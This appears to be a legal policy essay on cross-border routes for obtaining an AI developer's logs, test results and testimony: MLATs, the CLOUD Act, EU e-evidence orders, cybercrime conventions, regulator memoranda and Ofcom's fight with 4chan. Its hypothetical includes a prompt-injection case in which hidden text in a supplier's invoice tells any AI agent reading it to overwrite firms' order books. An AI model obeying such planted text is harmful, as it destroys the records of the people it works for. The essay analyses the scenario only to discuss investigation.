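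Many MLATs also allow a state to refuse a request if the offence is political, such as treason or sedition. A case about an agent that corrupts order records is unlikely to raise that question, but an investigation into what a chatbot said about a politician might. The United States is more likely to object on free speech grounds, because its constitution protects much speech that other countries punish. The Office covers these protections in its training sessions for foreign prosecutors, and the United States has refused to help France investigate a social media company.

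### Probable cause

The usual obstacle in American practice is the probable-cause standard in domestic law, rather than these grounds, which treaties cover at length. Investigators need a search warrant to get the content of electronic communications, such as the text of emails on a provider's server. A judge will issue one only if the application sets out precise facts showing that the place or account probably contains evidence of a crime. The same standard applies to requests from foreign and American prosecutors.

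Records about a customer's use of a service are easier to get than content, because the government has to show less than it would for a warrant. It can apply for a d-order, named after the paragraph of the statute that provides for it. One official told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that many countries had asked for content but could meet only the standard for a d-order, not the one for a warrant.

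This seldom leads to a flat refusal. The Office writes back with questions, the prosecutor in A answers some of them, and the Office may have to write again. Another official reported that "even some of our most sophisticated counterparts" often need at least one such round. To reduce the problem, the Office gave 238 training sessions or consultations in 65 countries between September 2016 and December 2019, but its lawyers had to fit these in alongside their cases. Some of the trainees were local prosecutors who might send a request to the United States once in several years.

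It is unclear which standard applies to an AI agent's logs, which might contain a customer's instructions, the documents the agent read, the messages it sent and a list of the tools it used, each with a time. The instructions and messages resemble emails, while the times and the list of tools are more like records of use. American statutes on stored communications date from 1986, before such logs existed, so a careful government attorney would probably ask for a warrant for all of it. The developer's pre-release tests are its own business records rather than anyone's correspondence, and a court could order the company to produce them without a finding of probable cause.

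The firms in A can avoid much of this trouble because they are the developer's customers, and American law allows a provider to disclose stored communications if the right person consents. If the firms ask for their own agents' logs, or authorise the developer to give them to the prosecutor, nobody may need a warrant. That doesn't work if the prosecutor needs the logs of customers elsewhere, or if the developer doesn't want to help.

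### How long it takes

Writers on MLATs often cite an average of ten months for requests to the United States. That figure comes from a review group that President Obama appointed in 2013, and much has changed since then. The auditors couldn't replace it with a better one because the Office was still using a case database from 1999, which didn't reliably show how long the Office's lawyers spent on legal review or when they started executing a request themselves.

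The figures they did find are for parts of the process. Before 2015 the FBI took 12 to 18 months on average to return results to the Office. It then set up a special unit for treaty requests, and from December 2016 to May 2020 the average was about four months. That average is for one item, such as a single account or interview, and a request often contains several. It also leaves out the Office's review and any correspondence with A.

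The Office had about 4,500 pending requests in 2013, when it reported that requests for computer records had grown tenfold since 2000. That year Latvia's chief prosecutor held a press conference to complain about American delays. By February 2016 the number of pending requests had reached nearly 6,300. More staff and the new teams helped reduce it to about 3,800 in May 2018, but it then generally rose until June 2020, when the auditors' data ended. The Office opened nearly 70 percent more cases in fiscal year 2020 than in fiscal year 2014.

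The Office also struggled to keep its staff. From the middle of fiscal year 2018 to the end of 2020, it hired 80 people and lost 79. Managers considered 120 to 150 cases per attorney manageable, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 attorneys on the two teams that handle incoming requests had more than that.

There is little recent information. In its *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*, the Department of Justice said that the Office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and that its response times might get longer. The earlier audit makes this claim believable, even though an agency asking for money has an incentive to say it is overwhelmed. The department replaced the old database in fiscal year 2025, so better figures may become available.

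The same document shows how much the Office can do for a case it considers important. French police were looking for Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose associates had killed two officials while freeing him from a prison transport. The Office executed dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts, and French and Romanian police arrested Amra and ten accomplices. The Office wouldn't give that much attention to a request about a corrupted order book.

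A reasonable guess is that an ordinary request for business records takes several months and one for message content takes most of a year, or longer if the first draft of the request is poor. That delay may be tolerable for a murder trial, but such a slow process would probably be useless to a regulator deciding whether an AI agent should stay on the market.

### Can a regulator use these treaties?

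Even a fast treaty process wouldn't help most AI regulators, because they seldom have a criminal case. The closest thing to an exception is Article 8 of the European Union's 2003 *Agreement on mutual legal assistance* with the United States, which came into force on 1 February 2010, according to the U.S. government's *Mutual Legal Assistance*.

An authority that relies on Article 8 must be investigating with a view to prosecution or referral to prosecutors, and must have a specific legal power to conduct such investigations. The State Department expected the main American beneficiaries to include the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which regularly refer cases to prosecutors. Each side must help the other's national authorities but can choose whether to help state and local ones.

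The test is looser than it sounds because it depends on what the authority has in mind when it makes the request. Under an explanatory note attached to the agreement, the duty to help still applies if the authority is also pursuing other sanctions, such as fines, or later decides not to refer the case. A regulator that seriously suspects a crime can therefore send a request through its central authority while continuing its own inquiry.

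An AI regulator can sometimes use Article 8 if its inquiry might uncover a crime, but not otherwise. Legislators in A could make some supervisory inquiries qualify by making it a crime to conceal a serious incident from the regulator, and by giving the regulator power to investigate the offence and refer it for prosecution. A would then have a criminal offence it may not otherwise want, and suspects could refuse to answer questions. A search warrant would also require the concealment to be a serious enough crime in the United States. A regulator that used the offence as a pretext for routine supervision would soon lose the trust of the American officials it depends on.

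The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models under the AI Act, would have trouble using this scheme. Article 8 provides for assistance to national authorities, and requests pass between the Justice Department and a member state's ministry or equivalent body. The AI Office is neither kind of body, and the penalties it can seek from model developers are administrative fines.

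According to the U.S. Senate report, the treaty between the United States and Britain obliges both countries to assist in "all forms of proceedings (criminal, civil or administrative)" that concern the investigation, prosecution or suppression of offences. This would include a civil action to confiscate a fraudster's house, but it would cover an inspection of a developer's safety documents only if somebody suspected an offence.

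In 2004 the two countries added the substance of Article 8 to their treaty. In the text published by the UK government, it appears as a new Article 1(1 bis) and adds to any help that the 1994 treaty already allowed for administrative authorities. That may leave a British regulator slightly better off than a French or German one, but the treaty is still a weak basis for a request from an AI regulator that doesn't suspect a crime.

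American law has another procedure that may suit regulators better. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal court can order a person in its district to give evidence for use in a foreign or international tribunal, even if the case doesn't involve a crime. In Intel v. AMD (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the European Commission counted as a tribunal when it decided competition cases. An AI regulator that both investigates companies and rules on their liability could argue that it is a tribunal too. But the regulator would be applying as a litigant, the judge could refuse, and no treaty would oblige the United States to help.

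### Two conventions for administrative cases

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, wrote two conventions for the cases that criminal treaties leave out. The 1977 convention (ETS 94) covers the service of documents in administrative matters. A regulator sends its notice to the central authority of another member state, which delivers it to the company. Under the 1978 convention (ETS 100), regulators can request facts and documents.

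Under ETS 94, B's own officials could deliver the notice from A's regulator, so B could hardly complain that the delivery violated its sovereignty. However, the convention doesn't make the developer answer, and B hasn't agreed to any fine that A may later impose. A's regulator could obtain documents through ETS 100, but B's officials could collect only what B's law allows in an administrative case.

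Few states have joined either convention. ETS 94 has about nine members, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, which joined in 2019. ETS 100 has about six, including Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and Portugal. European regulators have probably felt little need for general conventions because they have their own networks for competition, finance and data protection. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so the two conventions are of practically no use for obtaining information from most frontier AI developers.

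Conventions like ETS 100 show that states can agree on this sort of help. A similar convention that included the United States would give AI regulators much of what they now lack, and nothing in ETS 100's design is specific to Europe. But the United States lacks a reason to join one, since it would mostly be collecting evidence against its own companies.

### The agent incident as a supervisory inquiry

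Suppose the regulator in A only wants to know whether the developer kept the logs and ran the tests that A's law requires. It suspects carelessness at worst and expects the matter to end with a fine.

If a regulator requests information when nobody is investigating a crime, its own country's central authority would probably send the request back. If the request reached the US Justice Department, the Office of International Affairs would have to decline it. A US judge could not help either, because the statute on foreign requests covers only criminal matters. The European convention on obtaining information and evidence abroad in administrative matters (ETS 100) could help only if both countries were parties to it.

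The regulator could ask an American agency for help informally. An agency that already has the developer's documents might share some of them if its confidentiality rules permit. Otherwise the regulator has to go back to writing to the developer directly. It hasn't lost much by finding this out if it asked the developer on the first day to keep the logs.

### The same incident as a computer crime

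Now suppose the police in A find hidden text in a supplier's invoice that instructs any AI agent reading it to overwrite the order book. Someone apparently planted it to damage the firms. Deliberately damaging business records is a crime in A and would very likely be one in the United States, with a possible sentence of more than a year. The developer is a witness in this case, which is among those where the treaty works best.

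The prosecutor should first ask the American authorities to have the logs preserved until the formal request goes through. That request is fairly easy to write because there is a good case for probable cause. The firms can show the damage, the agent made the changes, and its logs ought to show what it had read just before. The firms' consent might also make a warrant unnecessary.

Obtaining evidence is harder if the prosecutor suspects the developer's managers of knowing about the weakness and hiding it from customers. To search their emails, the prosecutor needs facts suggesting that the emails contain evidence of fraud, but most of those facts are in the emails. The D.C. Circuit worried about a similar circular problem when it considered whether investigators could demand documents to prove effects at home. In practice, the prosecutor can start with the test results, which are easier to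 get and may show that somebody reported the weakness before release. A former employee might also provide information. With that evidence, the prosecutor can send a second request for the emails, which means another wait.

The treaty is most useful for getting the third thing A wanted, an explanation from the people who built the agent. An engineer in the United States can ignore a letter from a foreign regulator, but an American court can order the engineer to testify. Under the agreement with the European Union, the prosecutor can question the engineer by video, and deliberately lying is a crime under American law. The engineer can still refuse to give answers that might be self-incriminating.

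Prosecutors can't use a traditional request to watch the agent's communications live, although some newer agreements that let them go directly to a provider would allow it. They would also struggle to get continuing access to the model for testing. The statute allows a judge to make any order necessary to execute the request, so a court might let an expert run a few experiments that bear on the crime. But a prosecutor couldn't honestly call a year of safety testing by A's officials evidence for a case about an invoice, because such testing is supervision.

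Finally, A's regulator will want the evidence too, but the prosecutor may not be free to share it. Article 9 of the same agreement allows the requesting state to use the evidence in its criminal cases, in administrative proceedings directly related to the criminal investigation, and to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security. A regulatory action against the developer over the same incident would probably count as directly related. If the regulator wanted to use the test results to draft new rules or to inspect the developer's other products, A would first have to ask the United States, unless the evidence had already come out in open court.

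## Which newer agreements shorten or replace the treaty request?

Since 2018 some governments have agreed to let each other's investigators send orders straight to service providers, without a court in the provider's country approving each one. These agreements cover criminal cases and mostly concern the data of particular users. A prosecutor in A investigating the planted invoice could save months by using one. The AI regulator would need an agreement between regulators instead, and few of those exist for AI.

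### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs case. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant has no force in Ireland and that the US government should send Ireland a treaty request instead. Ireland told the court it would gladly consider one. The US government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

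A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The government had obtained the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on the privacy of stored messages. The judges applied the American presumption against extraterritorial effect and found no sign that Congress wanted these warrants to apply to servers abroad. The result was hard to defend as policy, because Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country users gave at sign-up and did not check their answers. A drug dealer in New York could have put his emails out of reach of an American warrant by claiming to live in Dublin.

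The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Before the Court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The Act gave the government what it had sought by requiring a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data that it possesses or controls, wherever the data is. In April the Court ended the case because there was nothing left to decide.

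The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements with other governments that allow American providers to comply with certain foreign orders for data. Without such an agreement, the 1986 law generally forbids providers to give the content of messages to a foreign government, even when that government's courts order it, so foreign police usually have to send a treaty request. According to LexBlog, an order under an agreement must concern a serious crime, identify particular accounts or people, rest on "articulable and credible facts", and be subject to review by a judge or another independent authority. The foreign investigator does not have to show probable cause, the standard that delays many treaty requests.

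An agreement doesn't itself create jurisdiction over a provider or a duty to produce data, according to Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019), so both have to come from the investigators' own law. Britain passed the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act in 2019 for this purpose, giving its investigators the sort of express power that the Serious Fraud Office had lacked against KBR. A British judge issues the order, without needing an American judge's approval, and a British government office checks it against the agreement and sends it to the company. A company that thinks the order falls outside the agreement can object to that office and then to the US Justice Department, which can rule that the agreement does not apply.

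The United States signed its agreement with Britain in 2019 and one with Australia in 2021. They took effect in 2022 and 2024, according to the legal publication Lawfare, which describes the talks with Canada and the European Union as lengthy. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) noted that the European talks were still under way in June 2026.

### How Britain has used its agreement

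By October 2024, two years after the agreement took effect, Britain had sent 20,142 requests to American providers, according to a Justice Department report to Congress cited by Lawfare. The United States had sent only several dozen to British providers. Most of the imbalance exists because people in both countries use American email and messaging services.

All but 37 of the British requests came under the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's surveillance law, and most of those were wiretaps. The other 37 were production orders for stored data. British investigators have therefore used the agreement mostly to follow communications live, and hardly at all to get stored records such as an AI agent's logs. The Justice Department called Britain's use of the agreement "robust", which is accurate for wiretaps but not for stored data.

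If A were Britain, its prosecutor could probably get an order for the damaged firms' logs, because deliberate damage to computer data is a serious crime there and the firms' accounts are easy to identify. The prosecutor would still need a treaty request for the managers' emails, since a foreign order may not target an American or anyone in the United States.

### European production orders

The European Union has a similar system for its members. Under the E-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider established or represented in another, regardless of where the data is. Ireland takes part but Denmark does not, according to the recitals published by the Council of the EU.

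The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* sets stricter conditions for more sensitive data. A public prosecutor can order subscriber details, or the internet address needed to identify a user, for any crime. A judge must issue or approve an order for the content of messages or for most data about when and where they were sent. For these orders, the crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or appear on a list that includes attacks on information systems.

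The provider then has ten days to answer, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. An authority that isn't ready to ask for the data can order the provider to preserve it for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30 days. Such an order would be useful for preserving the agent's logs.

Salgado and colleagues point out that the provider receives a standard certificate rather than the order itself, so it may have trouble noticing a legal defect in the underlying case. The provider can say that the certificate is incomplete, that it doesn't have the data, or that complying would break another country's law. If it raises a conflict with another country's law, a court in the investigating state weighs the interests of the two countries and may uphold the order anyway. American developers could easily face this conflict, because without an agreement between the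 EU and the United States, the ban in the 1986 law still applies to them.

A company outside the EU that has many users in the EU or directs its services there must appoint a legal representative in a member state to receive these orders. This resembles the Belgian courts' reasoning about Yahoo, but the company must now also provide an address. The representative must have the authority and resources to comply. If nobody answers an order, the representative's member state can impose a penalty of up to 2 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, and the representative is liable along with the company.

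When an order is for content or most traffic data, the investigators must also notify that member state's authorities, who have ten days to object before the provider hands anything over. They can object if the conduct is not a crime in their own country, unless it is on a list of serious offences. They can also object to protect legal privilege, press freedom or, in exceptional cases, fundamental rights. But the investigators can skip the notification if they reasonably believe that the crime took place in their own state and that the person whose data they want lives there. Both are true of the firms in A, so the developer would probably be the only one outside A to check the order.

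The system started before many governments were ready. A companion directive required member states to pass laws on the appointed representatives by 18 February 2026. The Commission sent warning letters to 22 of them on 27 March, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices, among the 22. On the day the Regulation began to apply, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states, so a prosecutor with a valid order might not know where to send it.

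### Two wider conventions

Two other treaties could extend faster procedures beyond Europe and America's closest allies. Many states outside Europe, including the United States, have joined the Budapest Convention of 2001, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. Its Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, lets investigators in one member state ask a provider in another directly for subscriber information. If the provider doesn't answer within 30 days, the investigators have to go through the provider's government. For traffic data, the Protocol offers a quicker exchange between governments. It also provides for emergency assistance and for questioning witnesses by video.

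Investigators can't use the Protocol to get content directly from a provider, and a state can opt out of direct requests for subscriber information. In the invoice case, a prosecutor could use the Protocol to find out who opened the email account that sent the invoice, but not to read the agent's instructions. The Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by the end of 2024 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

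The UN Convention against Cybercrime has a wider reach but a more traditional procedure. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than sixty states, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it isn't a computer crime. Requests go from one government to another, much as under an MLAT, with a network of contact points available day and night for urgent requests.

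The convention would mainly give a treaty channel to states that lack one. It might let A ask for logs held by a Chinese developer, though China could refuse on the usual grounds of sovereignty and security. Human rights groups and technology companies have objected that repressive governments could use such a broad duty to pursue their critics. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force. The UN's convention on organised crime needed the same number and took nearly three years to enter into force.

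### Do these rules cover chatbots?

These rules were written with email, messaging and cloud storage in mind, and it isn't obvious that they cover AI models. Under the E-Evidence Regulation, an online service can qualify if it lets its users communicate with each other, or if it stores or processes data for them and storage is "a defining component" of the service.

A chatbot usually fails the first test. According to Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive*, users must be able to write to one another, not just to the provider. But even a minor messaging feature would be enough, so a chatbot with group conversations might pass.

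The second test is more promising. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the services that qualify, although the law firm calls the definition unclear and recommends deciding case by case. A similar debate concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) classifies ChatGPT as a hybrid hosting service under that Act. Hosting means storing information for users, so the argument applies fairly well here too. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company already publishes reports under the Act for some features of its chatbot Claude.

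Orrick is probably right about the consumer products. People expect a chatbot to keep their old conversations and uploaded files, and would consider it broken if it lost them. The argument is weaker for a developer that only supplies a model to other companies' software and deletes each exchange soon afterwards. The agent in the invented case falls in between, because its logs may be part of what the firms pay for or merely a by-product. The Irish government's *Definitions* leaves each company to assess its own services, so a judge may be the first to settle the question.

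Chatbots fit more easily into the agreement between the United States and Britain. It covers private companies that let the public communicate, store data or process data by computer, and it does not require storage to be a defining component of the service. If the American rules on stored messages did not cover a developer, their ban on disclosure would not apply either, and the developer could voluntarily give the logs to foreign police.

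### User data and safety records

Even a developer that these rules clearly cover would not have to hand over its safety records. The E-Evidence Regulation defines content data broadly enough to include almost any digital file, so a prosecutor might try to apply it to the results of pre-release tests, but two other provisions make that very difficult. An order may only concern data pertaining to services the company offers in the EU. Unless its purpose is to identify a user, it must also specify the data sought by naming a user, an account or another unique identifier, and a report on whether a model can write malicious code doesn't belong to anyone's account.

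The American agreements have a similar limit. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Agreement*, a British order can require a company to produce only "covered data": communications, data that the company stores or processes for users, and records about those users and their activity. Covered data does not include the developer's risk assessments, the model's weights or internal messages about the incident. A prosecutor also cannot use either instrument to make an engineer answer questions. The treaty request is still the way to get such evidence in a criminal case.

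Even a request for logs is harder when the developer's customer is a business. A European order should normally go to what data protection law calls the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the data. When a firm in A uses an agent in its own business, the firm may well be the controller, with the developer processing data on its behalf. The prosecutor could send the order straight to the developer if sending it to the firm might harm the investigation, but that is hard to argue when the firm is the victim.

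### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of foreign police

OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) is the more detailed of the two. Its Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company serves most others. The American company may accept an order directly from a foreign authority "in some cases", if the order would bind a company in that authority's own country and if complying is consistent with American law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. Otherwise the authority must use an MLAT, an agreement under the CLOUD Act, letters rogatory or another channel between governments.

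The Irish company, by contrast, normally requires authorities outside Ireland to go through government channels and accepts direct orders only as an exception. This policy took effect in January 2026, before the E-Evidence Regulation applied. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, a French judge with a valid European order no longer has to use those channels.

Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, and doesn't specify a separate channel for foreign authorities. The form described in Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* collects the agency's country and supporting documents, and doesn't mention treaties. Anthropic can therefore decide case by case, but a foreign prosecutor can't tell in advance whether it will accept a direct order. If the data belongs to a business customer, Anthropic generally tells the authority to ask that customer first. In the agent's case,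 that would send the prosecutor back to the damaged firms.

Both companies make exceptions for emergencies that threaten life or physical safety. Corrupted order books would not qualify, unless perhaps the firms supplied hospitals.

The number of requests is growing quickly. OpenAI reported receiving 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Of these, 620 were for non-content data such as account records, 146 were for content and 28 were emergency requests. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported 20 requests for non-content data, two for content and seven to preserve data.

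Authorities seeking content have usually obtained it. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received and for seven of the 20 others. Neither company breaks these figures down by country or channel, so the figures don't show how often either has accepted a foreign order directly. They also cover only requests for user data and would not include a regulator's request for safety documents.

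### How securities regulators help each other

A regulator that doesn't suspect a crime can't use any of the instruments above. Financial supervisors had the same problem decades ago, because a person in one country could easily manipulate share prices in another. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) addressed it by introducing a memorandum under which regulators collect evidence for each other. About 130 authorities have signed it, including those of the United States and China, and they send each other several thousand requests a year.

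Suppose A's securities regulator suspects a trader in B. It writes to its counterpart in B, describing the facts, the rule the trader may have broken, and the records it wants. B's regulator uses its own powers under B's law to obtain bank and brokerage records or take a statement, and sends the results to A. A's regulator can use them to impose an administrative penalty, and the process need not involve a prosecutor or court. B's regulator can refuse if the request would require it to break B's law or would harm essential national interests. It can't refuse merely because the trader's conduct would have been legal in B.

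The memorandum isn't legally binding, and much of its success comes from how IOSCO admits members. An authority can sign only after other regulators have examined its country's laws and concluded that the authority can compel people to provide the information and is free to share it. Some governments have changed their laws to pass this review. Members can also sign an enhanced version from 2017, which also covers auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records.

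A similar memorandum for AI would suit A's regulator very well. It could cover incident logs, test results and staff interviews, with B's own officials collecting the information. But A needs a counterpart in B with the power to compel developers, and Congress has not created a federal AI regulator with that power. Securities regulators help each other because each expects to need help in return, so countries without a frontier developer would probably have to offer something else, such as easier access to their markets.

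### What the AI institutes share

The closest equivalent to IOSCO in AI is a network of government institutes that test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and a year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

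The members mainly share methods. They have run the same tests on the same models in several languages, including tests of whether agents leak confidential information or assist fraud, and compared how each institute set up the tests and scored the answers. Common methods help a regulator that wants to run its own tests on an agent. Without them, two governments can reach different conclusions about the same model because they tested it differently.

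But no member has promised to obtain a developer's documents for another member, and most of the institutes have no power to compel anyone. They usually see unreleased models with the developers' permission, under agreements that also restrict what the institutes may pass on. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, with the companies' cooperation. If A's regulator asked the American institute for the agent's pre-release test results, the institute would probably need the developer's permission to send them, so A might as well ask the developer directly.

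### A channel for incidents between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss a narrower exchange, in which each government would warn the other about serious AI incidents. In New York in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Their governments were worried about cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

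Days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They scheduled the next round of talks for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

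VietNamNet reported that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Trump said that the United States would not share its advances in AI because it was so far ahead, and that he had spent relatively little of his time with Xi on AI.

The definition of an incident matters most, because without an agreed one, each government could decide that its own embarrassing failures didn't qualify. Governments also can't report failures they don't know about, and a developer might notice a dangerous one weeks before any official does. Even a reliable channel would give Beijing or Washington only a warning, without the logs and test results needed to investigate. A regulator in a third country whose firms had suffered the damage would have no right to the warning or the records.

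## Must a regulator use the treaty if one exists?

A company that gets a direct demand from abroad often replies that the two countries have an MLAT, so the regulator should ask the company's government instead. Yahoo made roughly this argument to the Belgian prosecutor in 2007. Two American websites, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, have pressed it much harder against Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Neither website develops AI, but like the developer in country B, both have users in the regulator's country and no office, staff or servers there.

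### Emails to an image board

4chan is a message board where anonymous users mostly post pictures. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites with links to the United Kingdom to assess the risk of illegal content and keep a written record of the assessment. Ofcom, the British regulator, has explained that a significant number of British users is one of three links that count. To show that 4chan had enough British users, Ofcom relied on figures the site used to attract advertisers. 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7 percent of them British, according to the court ruling quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). That is about 1.4 million people.

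Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom issue notices demanding any information it needs for its online safety work, and ignoring one is a crime. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a notice asking for the record of its risk assessment. According to 4chan, Ofcom warned in the notice of a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and of up to two years in prison.

Ofcom emailed a second notice on 16 June. The covering letter of Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025) shows that Ofcom sent copies to 4chan's addresses for advertising, press and business enquiries. Across the two notices, Ofcom asked for the risk assessment and 4chan's worldwide revenue, but 4chan supplied neither.

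In August, Ofcom (2025) proposed a fine of £20,000 and a further £100 a day. It also proposed ordering 4chan to hand over the information or, if it had none, to explain why. 4chan could have satisfied that part of the order by replying that it had never done an assessment, though this would have admitted a different breach. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protected 4chan and that Ofcom had not served the notices properly.

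Ofcom confirmed the fine on 13 October 2025. Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* noted that it was the first financial penalty under the Act. The daily penalties stopped after 60 days, when they reached their maximum of £6,000, according to Ofcom's reply of 2 March 2026, published as *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. Smaller amounts were for the missing risk assessment and for gaps in the terms of service. Ofcom probably needed little help from 4chan to establish most of these violations, since anyone can open the site and see whether it checks ages. An AI regulator can't learn what happened inside an agent by visiting a website, so a refusal to answer hinders it much more.

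4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered Ofcom's new fine with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster. He told LBC that American lawyers joke that badly served papers are as "legally effective as hamster bedding". Brown (2026) reported in *4chan Sends Hilarious, Hamster-Filled Reminder That U.S. Companies Need Not Follow British* that Ofcom's director of enforcement compared websites like 4chan to companies that sell unsafe toys to British children, which they may not do wherever they are based. The comparison is a good defence of Parliament's right to make the rule, but enforcement is different because customs officers can seize toys at the border, while Ofcom has no goods to seize.

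### The suit in Washington

4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025), they claimed that Ofcom had violated their rights to free speech, to protection against unreasonable searches and to remain silent, and had not properly served some documents under the treaty between the United States and Britain.

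The constitutional claims were hard to make because the US Constitution restrains American governments, not British ones. American courts also don't let companies claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The free speech claim would become much stronger if Ofcom asked an American judge to enforce a fine, because an American court would then be pressuring the website.

Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case without considering any of this. It argued that it was immune because it was part of a foreign state, according to MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025). Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster* reported that three days after filing that motion, Ofcom told 4chan it was extending its investigation to age checks.

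On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with Ofcom that it was immune from the suit. American law lets people sue foreign governments over commercial activity, but he found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do. He wrote that the websites were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". As Curcio (2026) pointed out in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, he did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could enforce its penalties in the United States. Because Ofcom was immune, he also didn't have to decide whether it should have used the treaty.

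An Ofcom spokesperson said that the court had "acknowledged that we are within our rights", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. That overstated the ruling, because the judge expressed no view at the end of his opinion on whether Ofcom had violated any American's rights.

The judge also made some remarks that favored 4chan. He expected that Ofcom would need an American court to collect a fine, because the websites have no assets abroad. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne (2026) quotes these remarks at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* and considers the case effectively over. The remarks are not binding, because the judge had already dismissed the suit on other grounds, but other American judges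 would probably agree with them.

### Does a threat of prison make it a criminal case?

Ignoring a section 100 notice is a crime. The argument on the websites is that this makes the notice a criminal matter governed by the treaty, and that an email therefore has no legal effect.

Ofcom seems to have given little thought to the choice between email and the treaty. A member of the public asked it for any guidance on making that choice, and for any legal guidance on emailing criminal warnings to American companies. In its reply of 6 April, published as *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom said it held neither and referred the questioner to its general guidance on gathering information. By 26 February 2026, it had issued 197 section 100 notices to businesses with American addresses and had sent no requests under the treaty.

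The fact that ignoring a regulator's demand is a crime is weak evidence that the demand is part of a criminal case. In Britain it is also a crime not to fill in the census, but census officials are not investigating a crime when they deliver the form. Ofcom wanted to know whether 4chan had assessed certain risks. If it had not, Ofcom could fine it without a prosecutor or a criminal court, and Ofcom punished 4chan in the same way for not answering its notices.

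A British prosecution of 4chan for ignoring the notices would qualify for help under the treaty, and the prosecutor would have good reason to send the summons through it. The notices themselves probably couldn't qualify, because Ofcom sent them before anybody had committed the offence of ignoring them.

Oddly, the argument would also mean that the treaty prevents Ofcom from writing to 4chan even though Ofcom couldn't get the information through the treaty. The US Justice Department would have declined a treaty request from Ofcom because nobody was investigating a crime. The websites could reply that this follows from sovereignty, and that Ofcom has to go without the information if the United States hasn't agreed to help with British supervision.

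That position is reasonable, but it no longer depends on the treaty. It is the general objection to threatening penalties by post, which the D.C. Circuit accepted in the Saint-Gobain case. The websites sued in a court that must follow that circuit's rulings, so the precedent looks more useful to them than the treaty. But the D.C. Circuit was deciding what Congress had allowed an American agency to do, whereas Ofcom gets its power from Parliament.

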